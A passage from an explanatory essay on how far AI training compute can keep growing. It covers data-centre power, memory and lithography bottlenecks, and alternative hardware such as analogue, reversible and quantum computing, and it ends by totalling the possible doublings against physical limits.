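The largest individual sites have grown even faster, with the record for a single site's power doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* (2026). By November 2026 the largest site was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracked was Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which was due to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be a doubling about every 16 months, so growth will slow unless companies announce larger projects soon.

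The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, faster than power, which has doubled every ten, because chips have become more efficient. Growth in power adds 1.2 doublings a year and a 40% annual gain in efficiency adds another 0.5, for a total of 1.7 a year, or one every seven months.

Electricity may not be the first thing to run short. Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than people think. Developers can also spread a training run over several locations. Epoch AI has described a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

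Memory is the tightest constraint for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) says packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has been since. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three major HBM suppliers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

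AI chip designers could still use a larger share of the world's advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the computing. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* (2026) estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic. By outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, they could raise their use of logic at most eightfold, or three doublings, before factories had to expand.

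Those factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks* (2026), notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, reports his view that these machines will be the bottleneck from 2028 to 2030. He estimates that supplying a gigawatt of AI chips takes 3.5 machines, and that about 700 will exist by 2030. If all of them made only AI chips, they could support 200 gigawatts, 2.7 doublings above the capacity of late 2025. This is one analyst's estimate at second hand, but it allows fewer doublings than the electricity supply does, which agrees with Epoch AI's view that power is not the tightest limit.

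Epoch AI's most detailed forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which is 8.6 doublings above Grok 4. The Decoder reports that the study expected chip factories to supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training, enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. A single site could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, and several sites together could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts. Data was the most uncertain constraint, because developers could run out of new text within about five years. Images, video and audio might triple the supply, and models can also generate training data.

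After 2030, growth will depend more on how long construction takes. xAI built Colossus, a 300-megawatt cluster, in 122 days. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that very large data centres take one to three years to build, and that Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five. Companies have to commit the money years before they know whether the previous generation of models will pay for itself.

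### Stacking, light and analogue circuits

Going beyond the 7.7 doublings left in conventional chips would require a successor technology. Three of the candidates mainly reduce the energy used to move data. An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, of which the arithmetic takes about 0.15. Eliminating the rest would make the chip less than five times as efficient, a gain of about 2.2 doublings. The three candidates would largely provide this same gain, so a forecaster shouldn't count it separately for each.

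Stacked chips have layers of circuits on top of one another, which shortens the wires between them. AI chips already use stacked memory, called HBM, and Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, about twice as much as the H200. Stacking processors is harder because of heat. Two stacked H100s would produce 1,400 watts in the space of one, and would still cost as much and use as much electricity as two separate ones. Stacking therefore increases computing per square centimetre much more than computing per dollar or per joule. The 7.7 doublings that conventional chips can still gain already include most of the benefit, because shorter wires are part of that gain.

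Optical computing uses light to carry data or to calculate. Fibre-optic links already carry data between machines in data centres, and bringing them closer to the processor would save energy on long connections. An optical processor calculates by passing light through an adjustable network of components, so that the light that comes out represents the product of a matrix and a list of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their time on this calculation. But the machine has to convert data into light and back again, and the other steps in a neural network are difficult to do with light alone. In 2026 the links are useful to AI, but optical processors are still specialised and have not replaced GPUs for training large models.

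Analogue computing represents numbers by continuous quantities such as voltage. When a voltage is applied across a resistor, the current is the voltage multiplied by the resistor's conductance, and currents that meet on one wire add up. A grid of resistors can therefore do a neural network's multiplications and additions where it stores the parameters. This removes most trips to memory and makes the arithmetic itself more efficient, so the gain could exceed 2.2 doublings. Noise is the main weakness, because each extra bit of precision requires the circuit to distinguish differences half as large. Neural networks tolerate low precision, but training usually needs more precision than running a finished model, so analogue chips are better suited to running models. The leading AI chips of 2026 are still digital.

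### Reversible computing

Reversible computing is the only one of these candidates that could get past Landauer's limit. It uses gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. Lloyd's example is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. The first two pass through unchanged, so no information is lost. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps are enough for any computation.

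In an electronic circuit, this lets the circuit return charge to the power supply instead of losing its energy as heat. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, explains that the charge has a conducting path back only if the circuit undoes its calculation. Undoing it takes extra steps, and the circuit needs extra wires to hold the information it would otherwise discard.

The circuit must also run slowly, because the energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed. Running at half speed halves that energy but requires twice as many chips to do the same work. At the prices above, this would raise the total cost from $33,000 for one H100 and its electricity to $61,500 for two chips and half the electricity. Reversible computing makes sense only when chips are cheap compared with power. If chips cost $30 each, the best choice would be to run them ten times slower,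 which would lower the total from $3,030 to $600, a gain of 2.3 doublings (arithmetic).

Research on reversible logic is still at an early stage in 2026. For example, *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) is about a basic component. Superconducting circuits have come closest to the physical limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that lost 24kT of energy per junction, about 35 times Landauer's minimum at the same temperature. These circuits must be cooled to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, where even a perfect refrigerator uses 70 joules to remove one joule of heat.

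*RENESIS* recommends reversible circuits for highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, which describes neural networks well. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) applies energy recovery to a neural network, but the chip is small and far from being able to train a leading model.

### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A program makes the paths to wrong answers cancel out and the paths to right answers reinforce. For a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules, the known quantum methods need exponentially fewer steps than the best known conventional ones. A search through possibilities without any clues needs roughly the square root of the conventional number of steps, so a search that takes 2^100 steps would take about 2^50.

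Quantum computers save time by needing fewer operations, so their gains belong with those from better algorithms. Lloyd's limit on the operations a machine can perform each second applies to them too. Nobody has found a quantum method that gives a large speedup in training neural networks in general, and a quantum computer would have trouble even reading in the vast amounts of data involved. In 2026 developers still train their leading models on conventional chips. Quantum computers may help AI indirectly, for example by providing accurate data about molecules.

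### Adding up the room

Money buys both the chips and the electricity to run them, so money and electricity measure the same growth, and the sum can include only one of them.

The table uses power to count doublings in the world's total AI computing speed, starting from 30 gigawatts at the H100's efficiency. The figure for large-scale solar power uses Forethought's estimate that the economy could capture about 3,000 times as much energy on Earth as it does now, and assumes AI keeps its 30% share of electricity. The figures are rounded after adding.

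| Power used for AI | H100's efficiency | Limit of conventional chips | Landauer's limit, 20 bits per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 gigawatts, end of 2025 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| 1,000 gigawatts, about 30% of today's electricity | 5 | 13 | 29 |
| 3 million gigawatts, large-scale solar power on Earth | 17 | 24 | 40 |
| The Sun's entire output | 53 | 61 | 77 |

With conventional chips and today's electricity supply, the world's computing speed could double about 13 times. The training compute of one model could double more times than that, because no model has yet used more than a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the world has chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If all of them worked on one model for three months at 40% of their peak speed, the run would use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, 7 doublings above Grok 4. Together with the 13 doublings in the world's computing speed, that would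 allow about 20 doublings in one model's training compute.

Counting in dollars gives about the same total, with 10 doublings from spending 1% of world output and at most 11 from cheaper computing. Both totals assume that almost everything goes right, and the first also assumes that a single model gets all of the world's AI computing. Twenty more doublings of training compute are therefore just about possible with conventional chips, but a developer with only a tenth of the world's computing would need 3 more doublings from something new.

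Twenty doublings of effective compute are much easier to reach. The 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030 would supply 8.6 doublings from July 2025. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they would supply another 8.7 by the end of 2030, for a total of about 17 without a new hardware paradigm.

No combination in the table comes close to 100 doublings. Computers at Landauer's limit that used all of the Sun's output would still be 23 doublings short, and closing that gap with more power would take about eight million Suns. Reversible computers could close it by using less energy per operation, but they would also be slower. If each halving of energy per operation also halved speed, 23 more doublings on the same power would need 46 doublings of hardware, 23 to offset the lower speed and 23 to increase total computing. The integrated circuit's 26 doublings of transistors per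 chip don't indicate how many more doublings are possible, because most of them came from shrinking parts that were still far from these limits.

Better algorithms could still bring 100 doublings of effective compute within reach, but the table omits them because they have no known ceiling. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings. It assumes that a future model, GPT-6, will take 10^29 FLOP to train, 100,000 times as much as a human lifetime of learning, and that better data and better algorithms than the brain's could cut that compute by a further factor of between 10^4 and 10^10. Because the guess uses the brain as a reference point, it has all the uncertainty of the earlier brain-based targets, and no physical law fixes the number. If it is right, the 40 doublings from software and the table's 40 for large-scale solar power at Landauer's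 limit add up to 80. The other 20 would have to come from space, from reversible machines or from software that improves a millionfold more than Forethought guesses.
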